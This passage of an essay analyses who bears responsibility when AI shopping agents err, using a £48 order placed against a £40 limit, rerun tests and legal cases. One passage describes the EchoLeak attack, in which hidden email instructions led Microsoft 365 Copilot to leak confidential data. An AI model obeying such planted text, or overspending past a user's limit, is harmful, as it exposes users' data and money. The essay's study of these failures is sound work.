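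Before changing anything, the reviewer should check that the original input reproduces the order. Several reruns can match one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restored copies of 24 states in a simulated environment, using a fixed program instead of a model. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20%. The saved copies didn't include the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences.

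A live shop is harder to restore than a simulation because its prices and stock keep changing. To check a single click, the reviewer can avoid restoring the shop by sending the recorded input to the same model and reading its next action without carrying it out. To find out whether the agent would have noticed the mistake later, the reviewer needs a working copy of the site. If the developer has changed or withdrawn the model, the rerun only shows how its replacement behaves.

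Correcting a wrong step doesn't always make the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaced steps in failed runs and tested whether the outcome changed. It found validated repairs for 42.7% of those runs, but validated some of the repairs by predicting the outcome instead of running the agent again.

### Verdicts on the order page

Five parties could share responsibility for the £48 order. The site owner runs the shop's page, and the model developer trained the model. The agent builder wrote the software that captures the page and carries out the clicks, while the deploying firm offers the agent to its customers or staff. The user set the £40 limit. One company can have several of these roles. The divisions of fault below depend on who could have prevented the mistake and had reason to expect it, which may differ from who has to pay under a contract or statute.

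The structure-based agent acted soundly on an old total that its builder supplied. Its input included neither the correct total nor the snapshot's age. To confirm the verdict, the reviewer would change £38 to £48 in the tree and rerun the step. If the model now declines to order, the old snapshot caused the original order and the builder should fix the capture. If it still orders, it would have overspent even with the correct total, so the builder and the model developer both have something to fix.

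The builder has most of the responsibility in the first case. The deploying firm shares it if, for example, it used software meant for summarising pages to make purchases. The site owner displayed the correct price and the user gave a clear instruction, so neither is at fault. But the input standard would no longer excuse the model if it had a warning that the page might have changed and could have read the tree again.

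The only total in the screenshot-only agent's input was £48, so it either misread the figure or ignored the limit. Both standards count the order as a mistake. If the model can read £48 from the same screenshot, it probably failed to apply the limit correctly, and the model developer is responsible for that.

If the model reads £38 instead, the next test is to show it the original full-size image. If it then reads the price correctly, that points to the builder, whose software shrank the screenshot too far. If it still misreads a clear figure, the fault is in the model's vision, though the builder may still share responsibility for choosing this model for a task that depends on reading prices.

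**The hybrid agent** had the right value and followed the wrong one, so it fails by both standards. To confirm this, the reviewer could run the step 20 times with each combination of totals. These results are invented to show how to read such a test:

| Total in the tree | Total in the screenshot | Orders in 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| £38 | £48 | 16 |
| £48 | £48 | 0 |
| £38 | £38 | 20 |
| £48 | £38 | 2 |

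This model stays within the limit when both totals are £48, so it isn't simply ignoring the instruction. When the totals conflict, it usually acts on the total in the tree, whichever one that is. If it had also ordered most of the time when both totals were £48, the old tree would have been a poor explanation for the error.

The agent placed the order because the page tree was out of date and the model followed it over the screenshot. Both conditions were necessary. Suppose that switching to a model that follows the screenshot reduces the orders to zero, just as updating the tree does. Either change alone then prevents the orders that occurred in 80% of reruns, so adding the two effects would give an impossible total of 160%.

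Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's effect over every possible order of adding or removing the causes. Whichever problem the reviewer fixes first accounts for the full 80 percentage points, and fixing the other adds nothing, so each gets 40 on average. In an artificial test where it took two bad steps to cause a failure, Shah's method gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

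Parties that contribute equally to an error aren't necessarily equally to blame. The model chose the wrong total, and its developer should treat that as a defect. But the builder supplied two totals without saying which counted, even though hybrid agents are known to handle conflicting text poorly. The builder could also have had the page reread before payment. The builder therefore seems more responsible than the model developer for the product as a whole.

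A later check can change these verdicts. If a component responsible for catching an error misses it while the system could still recover, Chen, Wang and colleagues assign the failure to that point. If the builder had added a price check and it passed £48, the decisive failure would be at that check. Similarly, a user who approved a confirmation screen that clearly showed £48 would share responsibility for the order.

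### Three shorter cases

In the first case, a user asks a structure-based agent to save a basket for later. The button marked "Place order" has the accessible name "Save basket", and the agent clicks it. In the second, a screenshot-only agent has to choose free delivery from a menu that never appears in its screenshots. In the third, a hybrid agent buys a present from a page with very faint text saying that gift wrap costs £4 unless the customer unticks a box. The agent receives this text in its input but leaves the box ticked.

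| Party | False accessible name | Missing menu | Faint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Most, for publishing the false name | None, if the menu works normally | Most, for obscuring the charge |
| Model developer | Little, unless the model also had the visible label | Some, if the model guesses or pays anyway | Some, if the model could read the text |
| Agent builder | Some, for placing orders without a check | Most, for capturing an incomplete picture | Some, if the software doesn't check for extras |
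| Deploying firm | Some, if it didn't test checkouts | Some, if it didn't test its own computers | Some, if it promised to avoid extras |
| User | None | None | None |

**The false name** leads to different verdicts under the two standards, as Merj's misnamed buttons did. The click is wrong by the perceptual standard but reasonable by the input standard. If the user is blind and relies on a screen reader, the click is reasonable by both standards. If the agent doesn't click the button in a rerun with the correct name, the false name caused the mistake.

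The mismatch breaks WCAG's label rule, but some breaches matter more than others. W3C's *Technique F96* gives the example of a search button that reads "Go" but has the accessible name "Find in this site". That mismatch probably wouldn't harm an agent, because both labels describe a search. With "Save basket", the two labels describe different effects, so the site owner is much more at fault. The agent's builder is still partly responsible, because labelling errors are common enough to plan for, especially before a payment.

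The missing menu is a known limitation of Playwright's screenshots, and Google warns users of its sample agent about it. Google suggests either running the browser through a different service or adding a script that replaces the menu with one Playwright can capture.

Suppose the delivery box is set to express for £10. The agent clicks it, but the next screenshot shows no options. A person would have seen them, so failing to choose free delivery is a mistake by the perceptual standard. The agent isn't at fault for that by the input standard. But if it then pays while the box still reads "Express £10", it is at fault by that standard too, because it ignored a price in its input. It should have reported that it couldn't open the menu.

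The rerun would use a replacement menu that appears in the screenshot. If the agent then chooses free delivery, the main cause was the builder's screenshot capture, which missed the original menu. The site owner used an ordinary part of HTML and had no reason to expect trouble. Google advises close supervision of its preview tool, but a builder that sells a finished shopping agent can't assume its customers have read that advice.

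**The faint text** reverses the usual difference between the standards. A reasonable viewer would have missed the notice, so leaving the box ticked isn't a mistake by the perceptual standard. It is a mistake by the input standard if the model could read the notice and knew that the user didn't want extras. Software can read every line of a checkout page, and judging agents only by what a person would see would waste that advantage.

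Fault is assigned differently when the text is an attack. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it.

An agent that obeys such an email is at fault under both standards. A viewer would have seen nothing that justified sharing the information, and a stranger's instruction isn't the user's. The attacker, who isn't one of the five parties, is the most responsible. Ezell and colleagues point to Copilot's surrounding software, which didn't filter the email or block the harmful output. They also suggest that the model either failed to recognise the commands as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. They can't tell which without the model's input and reasoning, which aren't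 public. In a comparable attack on a firm's own agent, the firm would share responsibility if it had given the agent access to confidential files the agent didn't need.

### No ruling on this conflict yet

No published ruling, dispute or incident report appears to have depended on a disagreement between an agent's screenshot and its page structure. Moffatt's case against Air Canada involved two statements that a customer could read. Amazon's case against Perplexity is about access. According to PYMNTS, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026 because customers had authorised it to enter their accounts but Amazon hadn't. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit.

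The closest human comparison may be an older case about blind customers who had joined the Container Store's loyalty programme, whose terms required arbitration. Customers could join at a checkout terminal, according to the law firm Mintz (2019). The blind customers later sued because the store's terminals had no tactile keypads that they could use independently. A federal appeals court held that the arbitration agreement was unenforceable (*National Federation of the Blind v. Container Store, Inc*, Justia, 2018).

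Discrimination law protects blind customers, who can't read what appears only on a screen and didn't choose their disability. A structure-based agent can't read it either, but that is because its builder decided not to provide screenshots, so a court could reasonably be less sympathetic to the builder than to the customers.

Lawyers disagree about how far ordinary rules apply when an agent clicks "I agree". Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that in European law "the benchmark remains human" and the agent doesn't become the new reasonable consumer. Patel also expects courts to apply familiar rules, but thinks a user who never saw the checkout has a stronger argument that standard terms are unfair. It may also be unclear whether the user agreed by giving the original instruction or through the agent's later click. Both mainly discuss consent to terms,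 so they don't settle what an agent should have done with two conflicting prices.

### When everyone can point elsewhere

One objection to dividing responsibility is that nobody may end up with it. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* makes a similar point about disputed purchases, where everyone involved can reasonably argue that nothing went wrong. On the order page, the shop displayed the right price, and the model's developer can say that the model followed its input. The builder can blame a page that changed at the last moment. The deploying firm bought a product it expected to work, and the user only set a limit.

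Companies are already trying to settle the matter by contract. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who calls liability "wide open" and subject to negotiation from company to company. TechSpot reports that Target's terms require customers to pay even if a shopping agent orders the wrong items, and that Target tells them to review the agent's activity. Target still accepts returns under its usual policy. A customer reviewing an order can see that it cost £48, but not that the model received a price of £38.

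A bank may be no better able to investigate. It can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains. It would need the agent's logs even to confirm the £40 limit.

The best reply to the objection is that the builder chose the input. Google's *Computer use* documentation, for example, tells developers to write the code that takes screenshots and carries out actions. The builder also decides how old a snapshot can be when the agent makes a purchase, and is usually the only party that can compare the time of the snapshot with the time of the click. If the correct value never reached the model, the builder should be responsible unless it can show that someone else was the cause.

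The same should apply when the builder can't produce the input. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by deleting its logs. Patel predicts that, in disputes over contract terms, the party least able to reconstruct what happened will bear more of the loss. This is a commercial forecast, not a legal rule, but if it is right, builders will have a good reason to keep records.

The user should not have to work out which company's software failed before asking for a refund. The law firm Pinsent Masons, commenting on the Air Canada decision, expected courts to look first to the business that made the technology available to consumers. In the order-page case, the deploying firm could refund the user and then recover the money from the builder. The builder could in turn claim against the model developer if reruns showed that the model ignored a clear £48.

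The reply is weaker when the builder had little choice, as when a site blocks one kind of capture, or a model developer's tool may leave out part of the page without warning. It also doesn't help someone who sets up an open-source agent at home, because that person is both user and builder. If the old £38 came from their own settings, they would have no separate company to ask for the extra money.
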